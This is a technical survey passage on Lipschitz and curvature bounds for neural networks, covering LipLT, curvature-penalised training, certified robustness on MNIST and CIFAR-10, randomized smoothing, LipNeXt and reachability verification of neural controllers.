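LipSDP is a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation over matrices. The computation it needs rises steeply with size, so it is impractical for large networks. For plain layers of the form $\sigma(Wx)$, Entesari and colleagues found a solution that needs no search. The bound is $h$ times the norm of the matrix formed by multiplying each row of $W$ by its own length. For tanh, this is also the best bound LipSDP can give.

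### The loop transformation

The recursion also uses the squares of the constants $L_k$, so any overestimate in them is squared too. The obvious choice for $L_k$, the product of all the layer norms, ignores the fact that most activations never decrease. The slope of tanh, for example, lies between 0 and 1, but this product also allows for slopes down to −1.

The loop transformation, a device from control theory, exploits this by writing $\tanh z = \tfrac12 z + \psi(z)$. The slope of the remainder $\psi$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so half of the activation has become linear and merges with the weights on either side. For $f(x)=w\cdot\tanh(Wx)$ the result is

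$$L_f \le \tfrac12\,\|wW\| + \tfrac12\,\|w\|\,\|W\| .$$

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking a norm, so it accounts for whether the next layer amplifies the directions that one layer stretches. In the example, the bound falls from 6.09 to 4.63, and the true value is 3.16.

In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues extended this to any number of layers with a method called LipLT. At each layer, LipLT splits the signal into a linear part and a remainder, and adds up the norms of the resulting matrix products. Its bound is never larger than the product of the norms, and the two are equal for a single plain layer. Entesari and colleagues use LipLT for all the $L_k$.

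To test their bounds, Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network on images of handwritten digits, computed its curvature with their own algorithm and with Singla and Feizi's, and applied the same certification procedure to both results. Their own algorithm produced larger certified radii.

### Bounds at a point and in a region

All of these bounds are global. A verifier that asks about one image, or one box of states, can do better. In the anchored version of the compositional rule,

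$$L_{D(f\circ g)}(x) \le L_f\,L_{Dg}(x) + \|Dg(x)\|\,L_{Df}(g(x))\,L_g(x),$$

where a constant followed by a point is anchored there. The actual Jacobian norm at $x$ replaces one factor of $L_g$, and most of the other constants become anchored ones. Only $L_f$ stays global, because the second input can lie anywhere. For the example anchored at the origin, the true constant is 1.75 instead of 2.31.

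The anchored constant of an activation such as tanh has no closed-form expression, so Entesari and colleagues solve for it numerically on a grid of points and look up the values later. A strict proof must also allow for values between grid points. The anchored bounds, averaged over test images, were substantially smaller than the global ones on networks of several depths.

A local bound restricts the network's input to a region, which also restricts the input of every unit. In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, the input to a first-layer unit with weights $W_i$ stays within $\varepsilon\|W_i\|$ of its value at $x$. This narrows the range of $\sigma''$, and the same matrix bound applies with the narrower range.

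In the earlier example, if $x_1$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and $x_2$ between 0.75 and 1.25, both units receive inputs between 1.5 and 2.5, where $\tanh''$ lies between −0.328 and −0.052. The local $L_{\nabla f}$ on this box is about 0.98, less than half the global value. More usefully, $f$ is concave on the box, so a verifier computing an upper bound on $f$ can drop the quadratic term.

Singla and Feizi tried this on two-layer sigmoid networks. They started from the radius that the global bound certifies, computed the curvature inside that ball, used it to derive a larger radius, and repeated the process five times. The average radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58 on a normally trained network, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 on one trained to have low curvature. These gains need an extra check, because a curvature bound computed for one ball is guaranteed only inside that ball, and each enlarged radius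 extends beyond the ball used to derive it.

For deeper networks, they found that replacing the global maxima of $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ with local maxima over all the units barely improved the result, because a single unit near the steep part of its curve is enough to keep such a maximum high. Bound propagation on the Jacobian avoids this by tracking every entry separately. It first passes ranges forward through the network to find the possible inputs of each unit, turns these into ranges for the slopes, and then multiplies the ranges through the chain rule. RecurJac, by Zhang and colleagues, works recursively through the layers in this way and produces an upper and a lower bound for each entry of the Jacobian.

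In the same box, the slope of tanh lies between 0.026 and 0.181, so the first entry of the gradient lies between 0.079 and 0.543, and the second between 0.026 and 0.181. The local $L_f$ is at most 0.572, compared with 3.16 globally. Since both entries are positive, $f$ increases with both inputs, and evaluating it at the upper corner of the box gives its exact maximum over the box.

RecurJac bounds the values of the Jacobian, which gives a local $L_f$. To get a local $L_{\nabla f}$, a verifier can put ranges for $B_k$, $F_k$ and $\sigma''(u_k)$ into the Hessian formula. Wei and colleagues used interval bound propagation for the gradient, the Hessian and the third derivatives in their largest case, a robot arm with eight state variables. Combining ranges can overestimate the result, as interval arithmetic does on $x-\tanh x$, and splitting the region into smaller boxes again reduces the error.

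### Growth with depth

Suppose that every layer has Lipschitz constant $c$ and that every layer's Jacobian has constant 1. The compositional recursion then adds up to

$$D_N = c^{N-1}\left(1+c+c^2+\dots+c^{N-1}\right).$$

With $c=2$, the bound is 6 for two layers, 120 for four and 2,016 for six, so each further layer multiplies it by about $c^2$. With $c=1$, the bound is 2, 4 and 6 for the same depths, but ordinary training does nothing to keep $c$ near 1.

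Singla and Feizi measured the effect on networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, trained on adversarially altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared the upper bound from the norm recursion with a sampled lower bound. For each pair of correct class and runner-up, the lower bound is the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any test image with that pair. They averaged both bounds over all pairs with at least 100 images. For the regularised networks, they added a penalty on the upper bound to the training loss, with a weight of 0.01.

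| Network | Ordinary: sampled | Ordinary: upper bound | Regularised: sampled | Regularised: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2 layers | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Tanh, 2 layers | 13 | 108 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Tanh, 3 layers | 134 | 17,768 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Tanh, 4 layers | 914 | 37,148,156 | 1.9 | 12.2 |

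Without regularisation, the ratio between the bounds grows from about 10 at two layers to about 4,000 for the four-layer sigmoid network and 41,000 for the four-layer tanh network. The sampled curvature also rises, 12-fold and 71-fold respectively, so the deeper networks do bend more. Some of the gap may not be slack in the upper bound, because the test images cover a tiny part of the input space and the sharpest bend may lie elsewhere. The true constant is unknown but lies between the two columns.

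The certified radius shrinks less than these ratios suggest, because it is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_{\nabla f}}$. With a violation of −1 and a gradient of norm 1 at the test point, the radius is 0.141 when $L_{\nabla f}=87$ and 0.0024 when $L_{\nabla f}=343{,}582$. This 58-fold reduction was still enough to leave the ordinary three- and four-layer networks with no certified images at the radius tested.

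Regularisation shrinks the upper bound far more than it shrinks the sampled curvature, so the ratio between them falls to between 2 and 6.5. Training can evidently produce weights for which the norm recursion is fairly tight. The gap still widens with depth, but the penalty keeps it manageable at four layers.

### Layers that cannot stretch

Another way to prevent the growth is to build the network from 1-Lipschitz layers, so that $c=1$ by construction. Wei and colleagues consider three designs, all of which use activations with slopes between 0 and 1:

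- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm.
- Orthogonal layers use matrices that preserve lengths as far as their shape allows. A formula called the Cayley transform produces such matrices from freely trainable numbers.
- Sandwich layers put the activation between two weight matrices and constrain the pair jointly, so each matrix may have a norm above 1 as long as the whole layer does not stretch distances.

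A network made only of such layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. To allow a larger constant $\gamma$, Wei and colleagues multiply both the input and the output by $\sqrt\gamma$. For spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers, they prove that each output satisfies

$$\|\nabla^2 f\| \le \gamma^{3/2}\,h\,(N-1),$$

which grows only linearly with the number of layers. The exponent is 3/2 because scaling the input by $\sqrt\gamma$ multiplies second derivatives by $\gamma$, and scaling the output contributes another $\sqrt\gamma$. Allowing four times the slope therefore costs eight times the curvature bound.

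For sandwich layers the growth is also linear, but the bound is $2\sqrt2/\kappa$ times as large, where $\kappa$ is a scale the designer can choose. A large $\kappa$ shrinks the values entering the activations and enlarges the values leaving them. The units then operate near the middle of their range, where tanh is almost straight, so the network becomes more nearly linear and loses curvature.

The linear growth also depends on how one bounds the outgoing derivatives $F_k$. Singla and Feizi take absolute values of the weight matrices, which can remove the benefit of orthogonality. For example, a 16-by-16 orthogonal matrix can have $\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ in every position. It preserves all lengths, but the matrix of its absolute values has norm 4, so the bound from their recursion could still grow fourfold per layer. Wei and colleagues instead bound the length of $F_k$, which 1-Lipschitz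 layers cannot increase.

One study compared its own bound for orthogonal layers with Singla and Feizi's bound for ordinary networks. It used randomly initialised tanh networks with two inputs, two to five layers and 16 units per hidden layer, and drew 20 sets of weights for each depth. Singla and Feizi's bound grew much faster with depth. The networks were untrained, so the comparison shows how the bounds behave at the start of training, but not how they would compare for trained networks of equal accuracy.

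These layers reduce the network's expressive power somewhat. The network cannot represent any function steeper than $\gamma$, nor can it represent many functions within that limit. The running example has a Lipschitz constant of 3.16, but representing it exactly with the same two units and matrices of norm at most 1 requires $\sqrt\gamma$ to be at least as large as both $\|W\|=2$ and $\|w\|=3.04$, so $\gamma$ must be at least 9.25. Spectral normalisation has a further drawback in deep networks because it limits only the most stretched direction, and the others may shrink at every layer until the output hardly responds to them. Orthogonal layers reduce this problem, though the activations still shrink some changes.

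Wei and colleagues accept this limitation because a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by any positive number, so limiting its slope does not rule out a solution in principle. Halving a controller's commands, however, changes what the system does, so Wei and colleagues suggest giving the controller a larger $\gamma$ where necessary.

### The Hessian's own constant

The Hessian bound from the previous section needs $L_{\nabla^2 f}$, a limit on how fast the Hessian changes. Wei and colleagues obtain it by differentiating the Hessian formula once more. In the term for layer $k$, three things can change as the input moves:

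- The incoming Jacobian $B_k$ changes because the slopes in earlier layers change. It appears twice, so this contribution counts double.
- The outgoing derivatives $F_k$ change because the slopes in the layers after $k$ change.
- The bend $\sigma''(u_k)$ itself changes, at a rate that the third derivative of the activation limits.

The derivatives of $B_k$ and $F_k$ are second derivatives of parts of the network, and the method bounds them by adding up one contribution per layer, each proportional to $h$. Every pair of layers therefore contributes to the total. For spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers, the result is

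$$\gamma^2\left[\tfrac32\,h^2\,(N-1)(N-2) + h_3\,(N-1)\right],$$

where $h_3$ is the largest magnitude of $\sigma'''$, which is 2 for tanh. This grows with the square of the depth. The values below are for tanh and $\gamma=1$.

| Layers | Bound on $L_{\nabla f}$ | Bound on $L_{\nabla^2 f}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 18.7 |
| 9 | 6.16 | 65.8 |

Wei and colleagues state this bound only for changes along one coordinate at a time, which gives their verifier a looser remainder on boxes. The restriction is unnecessary because rotating the input space leaves every quantity in the bound unchanged. The same number therefore holds for every direction and is a bound on $L_{\nabla^2 f}$.

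They acknowledge that these constants are loose, but argue that this matters less during branch and bound, because the constants appear only in remainder terms that shrink quickly as the boxes get smaller. Splitting can therefore compensate for a poor constant, but it creates more boxes.

### Where no finite constant exists

For ReLU, $h$ is infinite and every formula in this section for $L_{\nabla f}$ fails. Singla and Feizi avoided this problem for two-layer networks. Within a given ball, each ReLU unit receives a limited range of inputs, and over that range two quadratic curves can enclose the ReLU. Adding these bounds across units gives a quadratic lower bound on the margin, and hence a certified radius. On a normally trained network, the average radius against the runner-up class was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method. The curvature in these bounds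 comes from enclosing the ReLU's corner, not from the network itself, and the method does not yield a gradient-Lipschitz constant.

Dot-product attention fails for a different reason. It is smooth, but its derivatives grow with its input. Consider a single attention head acting on three numbers, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, with all its weights equal to 1. The output at the first position is an average of the three numbers, weighted by the exponentials of their products with the first. The three attention weights are equal at this input, and the derivative with respect to the first number is $(1+2t^2)/3$. As $t$ grows, this slope and its rate of change both increase without limit, so neither $L_f$ nor $L_{\nabla f}$ is finite. The compositional rule therefore cannot give a finite bound unless the verifier restricts the inputs to a bounded region.

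### Computing costs

The global bounds take little computation. A verifier can compute them once and reuse them, because they depend on the weights and, for a classifier, on the pair of classes, but not on the input. Most of the work is computing matrix norms. Entesari and colleagues estimate that the norms for a single layer take about as many multiplications as passing an input through that layer. The steps that take the most computation are LipLT, which multiplies matrices across many pairs of layers, and finding the Lipschitz constants of the individual Jacobians. Networks with 1-Lipschitz layers don't need the LipLT step, because the constants it would compute are 1 by design.

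Computing derivatives at the centre of each box takes most of the time in branch and bound. For a network with $n$ units per layer and $d$ inputs, Wei and colleagues estimate that each box takes about $Nn^2$ operations for the value bound, $Nn^2d$ for the gradient bound and $Nn^2d^2$ for the Hessian bound. With eight inputs, the Hessian bound therefore takes about 64 times as many operations per box as the value bound, so it is faster overall only if it reduces the number of boxes by more than that factor.

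Singla and Feizi timed complete certificates on a CPU. Each image took about 0.2 seconds for networks with two layers, 0.5 with three and 0.8 with four. CROWN took about 0.2, 1.6 and between 4 and 6 seconds. These times are not directly comparable, because CROWN handled images one at a time while Singla and Feizi's code processed them in batches. Singla and Feizi's quadratic method for ReLU was much slower, taking 2 to 4 seconds per image with two layers.

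Both groups compute matrix norms by power iteration, which can make the bound unsound. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction the matrix stretches most. Every intermediate result is at most the true norm, so stopping early gives a value that is slightly too small. Singla and Feizi use 25 iterations, and Entesari and colleagues assume only one when estimating how much computation their method needs. An underestimate does little harm in a training penalty, but a certificate needs a value guaranteed to be at least the true norm, for example from a full singular value decomposition with an allowance for rounding error.

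## Certifying and training classifiers

The gradient-based radius covers one pair of classes at a time, but any incorrect class could end up scoring higher than the correct one. Entesari and colleagues therefore compute the radius for every incorrect class and keep the smallest. This gives a closed formula that needs one gradient per incorrect class, or nine for a ten-class classifier.

A lower-scoring class can have a smaller certified radius than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up's score is 1 below the correct class's, another class's is 1.5 below, and $L_{\nabla f}=2$ for both score differences. If the gradients of these differences have norms 1 and 4, the radii are 0.618 for the runner-up and 0.345 for the other class.

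Researchers summarise such radii as certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. The measure counts only correct answers because a certificate shows that an answer is stable but doesn't show that it is correct, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly under every change within that radius. Attacks give an upper limit because each successful attack is a counterexample to robustness on that image.

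### The dual problem

Singla and Feizi's earlier method takes more computation and can find a larger radius. Let $f$ again be the rival's score minus the correct class's, so that $f(x)$ is negative. The true distance $r$ to the decision boundary is the length of the shortest $\delta$ with $f(x+\delta)=0$. Searching for this $\delta$ directly is hard because the boundary can have any shape. The method instead drops the constraint and rewards progress towards the boundary at a rate $\mu\ge 0$:

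$$d(\mu)=\min_\delta\left[\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2-\mu f(x+\delta)\right].$$

At the nearest boundary point $f$ is zero, so the bracket equals $\tfrac12r^2$. The minimum over all $\delta$ cannot be larger than that, so $r\ge\sqrt{2d(\mu)}$ for every $\mu$. Finding the $\mu$ that gives the largest bound is the dual problem. (Singla and Feizi write it with the opposite sign, because they work with the margin.)

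The bound holds only if $d(\mu)$ is the true minimum. A search that stops at a local minimum that is not global returns too large a value, which could make the certificate false. This cannot happen if the curvature of $f$ is bounded and $\mu$ is small enough. The Hessian of the bracket is $I-\mu\nabla^2 f$, so if the eigenvalues of $\nabla^2 f$ are at most $M$, those of the Hessian are at least $1-\mu M$. The bracket is therefore convex whenever $\mu\le 1/M$, and every local minimum of a convex function is global.

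Bisection finds the best $\mu$ in this range by raising $\mu$ if $f$ is still negative at the minimiser and lowering it otherwise. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of $\mu$ with up to 20 descent steps each, so one rival can take 600 gradient computations, compared with one for the closed formula. A strict proof must also allow for the small error that remains when the descent stops.

The lower bound $\sqrt{2d(\mu)}$ on $r$ is exact if $f=0$ at the minimiser. The minimiser then lies on the boundary, so its distance from $x$ is at least $r$. That distance also equals $\sqrt{2d(\mu)}$, which is at most $r$, so it must equal $r$. The minimiser is therefore the closest point at which the classifier's answer changes to that rival.

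For example, let $f$ be a straight line that starts at −1 and rises with slope 1, so the true distance is 1. A verifier that knows only an upper limit $M$ on the curvature gets these results:

| Curvature limit $M$ | Closed formula | Dual bound $\sqrt{2d}$ | Distance to the minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.732 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 1 | 1 |

With the same curvature limit, the dual bound is never smaller than the closed formula's radius. The formula assumes that $f$ bends upward at the maximum rate all the way from $x$, whereas the dual search also uses the actual function at other points. However, Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance to the minimiser, which equals the dual bound when the check succeeds but is smaller when it fails. In the first row, this distance is even smaller than the closed formula's radius.

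The check can succeed only if $rM$ is at most the gradient norm at the nearest boundary point. Geometrically, the bound on $f$'s curvature must guarantee that the boundary bends less sharply than a sphere of radius $r$ around $x$. This is easier to satisfy for images close to the boundary and for networks with low curvature. Singla and Feizi measured how often it happened on MNIST, with and without a training penalty on curvature:

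| Sigmoid network | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: exact distance | Penalised: accuracy | Penalised: exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

### Training with a curvature penalty

Training the penalised networks minimises the usual loss plus $\gamma K$, where $K$ is the upper bound on curvature and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. This requires the derivative of $K$ with respect to the weights, and therefore the derivative of each matrix norm. If $v$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $Wv=\|W\|u$, the derivative of $\|W\|$ is $uv^\top$. The weights change little in each training step, so one power iteration from the previous step's vectors keeps $u$ and $v$ up to date.

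Singla and Feizi's full training method also replaces each training image with the worst image within a chosen distance $\rho$. It finds this image by solving a second dual problem, which maximises $f$ minus a weighted distance term. The problem is convex if the weight is large enough to offset the curvature, and a solution at distance exactly $\rho$ is then provably the worst case. For $\rho=0.5$, this check succeeded on every image for the penalised networks. For the ordinary networks, it succeeded on 5% of images with two layers and on none with three or four. Standard adversarial training also uses altered images, but its attack only approximates the worst case.

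The effect on certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was large:

| Sigmoid network | Ordinary training | Penalty, $\gamma=0.01$ | Penalty and worst-case images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 layers | 0% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 layers | 0% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 97.2% and 98.6%. The zeros do not mean that the ordinary deep networks were easy to fool. On the ordinary four-layer network, the bound-propagation method CROWN certified an average radius of 0.195, while the curvature method certified only 0.0045. With the penalty, CROWN's average rose to 0.41 and the curvature method's rose to 1.05. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the network easier for the curvature method to certify.

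Singla and Feizi also tested a radius of 1.58, which is equivalent to changing every pixel of an MNIST image by about 14 of its 255 brightness levels. They compared softplus networks trained with their full method against networks trained with two methods that they group as interval-based. The table gives the better interval-based result for each depth, which always came from a ReLU network.

| Layers | Curvature: certified | Curvature: unaltered | Interval-based: certified | Interval-based: unaltered |
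|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 98.68% | 44.96% | 89.49% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 97.43% | 44.74% | 87.77% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 95.60% | 44.66% | 90.17% |

The lead shrinks from 25 percentage points at two layers to 9 at four. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it falls from about 6 points to 1.5. The curvature figures may also be too high, because Singla and Feizi by default certified each image only against the runner-up class. They excluded CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, from this comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

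### Results on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to CIFAR-10 in 2024. They considered rewarding a large certified radius for each training image, but penalised the global curvature bound instead because this required less computation. They strengthened the penalty whenever training accuracy rose above 60% and weakened it otherwise.

Their radii are multiples of 36/255. A change of size 36/255 could alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by less than one level each. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at three radii. "Lipschitz-based training" refers to CRM, an earlier method that uses bounds on $L_f$ to enlarge the certified radii.

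| Network | Training | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 8 layers | Ordinary | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Lipschitz-based | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | Ordinary | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Lipschitz-based | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
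| 1-Lipschitz, 4 layers | No penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | Curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty outperformed Lipschitz-based training on both unconstrained networks, but the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy was still almost 19 points lower than with normal training. On the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.6, 4.3 and 5.1 points at the three radii. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large a disturbance the designer expects.

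The table does not show whether these gains come from flatter networks, from using the gradient in the certificate, or from both. Using the gradient did help for a penalised fully connected network, where the gradient-based radius was larger than the value-only radius for every test image.

### Attack certificates

An attack certificate proves that some input within a given distance is misclassified. It is enough to prove that one incorrect class must score higher than the correct class, so Entesari and colleagues take the smallest distance over all incorrect classes for which the formula gives an answer.

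They applied this to another fully connected network, which classified 56.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 47.16% at radius 36/255. The formula gave attack certificates for 808 images, 645 of them within that radius. Excluding those 645 images leaves a maximum possible robust accuracy of 49.74%. The network's true robust accuracy at that radius must therefore lie between 47.16% and 49.74%, and no certification method can certify more than 49.74% for it.

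Projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary attack that repeatedly steps towards a misclassification while staying within the allowed distance, narrowed the range further by reducing accuracy to 48.46%. It therefore fooled the network on about 773 images, more than the formula had covered. But attack certificates need no search, since they reuse the gradients and constants from the certified radius.

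They are much weaker on 1-Lipschitz networks, where Entesari and colleagues could certify attacks on only about 150 of some 5,000 correctly classified images, all with a change smaller than 0.07. The formula requires $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ge 2L_{\nabla f}|f(x)|$. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gradient of the difference between two scores has norm at most $\sqrt2$, so only images with a margin of at most $1/L_{\nabla f}$ can qualify.

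### Robustness without a certificate

Lower curvature can also make a network harder to attack without proving that it is robust. Mustafa and colleagues derived their radius from the largest Hessian norm in a ball, but computing that maximum during training took too much computation. They assumed that the Hessian norm at the training image was close to the maximum, and penalised an estimate of the norm at that image from ten optimisation steps. This penalty does not bound the curvature elsewhere in the ball.

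They therefore tested their networks only with attacks, using two versions of PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts each. On MNIST, the Hessian penalty and a simpler gradient penalty performed similarly up to a distance of 4, beyond which the Hessian penalty did better. On Fashion-MNIST, the Hessian penalty also beat the gradient penalty, but adversarial training did better up to a distance of 4. These results are upper bounds on robust accuracy because a stronger attack could lower them.

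The same caution applies to the best empirical defences. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. This figure is not comparable with the certified accuracies above, because it is not backed by a proof and the attacks were limited by the change to each pixel rather than by total Euclidean distance.

### Randomized smoothing

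A gradient bound normally requires a smooth network, but randomized smoothing can make any classifier smooth. It runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent output class. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier outputs this class for a noisy copy of $x$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Even if the base classifier's output jumps at a boundary, $p$ changes gradually, because a small change in $x$ moves only a small fraction of the noisy copies across that boundary.

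Singla and Feizi proved that smoothing bounds curvature, and a short calculation gives a constant. Let $b$ be 1 where the base classifier picks the winning class and 0 elsewhere, and let $z$ be the component of the noise in some direction, in units of $\sigma$. The second derivative of $p$ in that direction is the average of $(z^2-1)\,b/\sigma^2$. Its maximum is $0.484/\sigma^2$, reached when $b$ is 1 exactly where $|z|>1$, and its minimum is $-0.484/\sigma^2$. The gradient of $p$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.484/\sigma^2$ for every base classifier, including a deep ReLU network.

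The standard smoothing certificate uses only the value of $p$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, and the winning class keeps more than half the probability up to a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, asked how much the gradient could add. They proved that at any point $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$,

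$$p(x')\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a+p(x))-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

The worst base classifier picks the winning class only in a slab between two parallel planes, and $a$ is the probability that the noise lands beyond the farther plane. The gradient norm determines $a$. At the largest gradient possible for a given $p$, $a$ is zero and the formula reduces to the standard certificate. At zero gradient, the losing probability is split equally between the two sides, and the radius is at its largest. For $\sigma=1$, the radii are as follows, rounded down:

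| Probability $p$ | Radius from the value alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.32 | 2.57 |

The apparently substantial gain at $p=0.6$ requires a point where the gradient is small. Points with $p$ near one half more often lie on a slope towards the decision boundary, where the gradient is large. In a two-dimensional test with two interleaved spirals, Levine and colleagues found mostly marginal gains, with noticeable ones near the middle of a class surrounded by the other. They call this a fundamental negative result because their bound is tight, so no method that uses only $p$ and its gradient can certify more.

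Estimating the gradient reduces the benefit further. A smoothed classifier has no formula, so the certifier has to estimate $p$ and its gradient from random samples. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) estimates that the full gradient vector would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. The certificate needs only the gradient's norm, which is easier to estimate, but Levine and colleagues still used 100 million samples on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They then designed a variant, dipole smoothing, whose sample requirement does not depend explicitly on image size. It improved the certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only marginally.

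### The best certified classifiers in 2026

The leading deterministic certificates now come from 1-Lipschitz networks and do not use a Lipschitz bound on the gradient. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reported the best certified accuracy to date among such methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Its ImageNet networks had one to two billion parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz-based models by up to 8% at radius 1. That radius is about seven times the smallest one in the 2024 CIFAR-10 table. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, and their gains had levelled off as they grew.

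LipNeXt's main advance is in training. Earlier methods typically computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, whereas Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrices directly and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions. This follows from their proof that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

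The certificate is the value-only radius. If the vector of scores moves by at most $\|\delta\|$, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$, so the radius is the margin over the runner-up divided by $\sqrt2$. Computing it takes one pass through the network. Brau and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 image to illustrate why the known constant matters. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

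More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images has raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8%, and that one study on CIFAR-10 found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

Work that limits the change to each pixel separately has also relied on output bounds. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replaced the ReLUs that contributed most to loose local bounds with linear functions, which a verifier can handle exactly. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this tightened the local Lipschitz constants and improved certified robustness. Luo and colleagues' survey also organises certification around global and local bounds on the output.

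Gradient bounds have two disadvantages for LipNeXt on ImageNet. The network's activation is based on the absolute value, which has a corner at zero, so the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, $L_{\nabla f}$, is generally infinite. A gradient-based certificate would also need up to 999 gradients per image, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

A more basic obstacle is that knowing the gradient of a good 1-Lipschitz classifier adds little to the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe an ideal two-class classifier whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary. Its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, the largest that the constraint allows, so the value-only radius is already exact. The 2024 results show that a real 1-Lipschitz network with one million parameters could still gain from a curvature penalty. It is not known whether a smooth network a thousand times larger would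 gain as well.

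## Bounding where a controlled system can go

A classifier's certificate covers a single pass through the network, but a controller's verifier must follow the closed loop through time. In the usual task, as described in *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022), the verifier is given a set of starting states, a goal region and some obstacles, and must prove that every trajectory avoids the obstacles at each of a fixed number of steps and finishes in the goal.

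The systems in their experiments advance in discrete steps, with $x_{t+1}=\mathrm{next}(x_t)$ and

$$\mathrm{next}(x) = Ax + B\,\pi(x) + q.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own, $B$ describes how the command $\pi(x)$ affects the state, and $q$ is a constant term, such as the effect of gravity.

Computing exact reachable sets takes too long even for simple systems, so verifiers compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains every reachable state. The system cannot hit an obstacle that lies entirely outside the enclosure, but the result is inconclusive if the enclosure touches an obstacle, because it may include states that the system can never reach.

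Each enclosure is the starting set for the next step, so any excess carries forward. Suppose a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45° at every step, starting from a square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide, and the next step starts from that larger box. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Control theorists call this the wrapping effect.

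### One maximisation per face

To place one face of a box, a verifier needs an upper bound on how far the next state can extend in that face's outward direction $c$. It therefore bounds the maximum of

$$f(x) = c\cdot\mathrm{next}(x)$$

over the current enclosure. A box has two faces per coordinate, so a quadrotor with six state variables needs 12 maximisations per step and 120 over ten steps. Adding more directions cuts the corners off the box and gives a tighter enclosure, at the price of one more maximisation each.

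Entesari and colleagues simulate some trajectories and rotate the box at each step to align it with the directions in which the simulated states spread most. The simulations determine only the box's orientation, and every face still gets a proven bound. The enclosure is therefore valid even if the sample is unrepresentative, though it may be looser.

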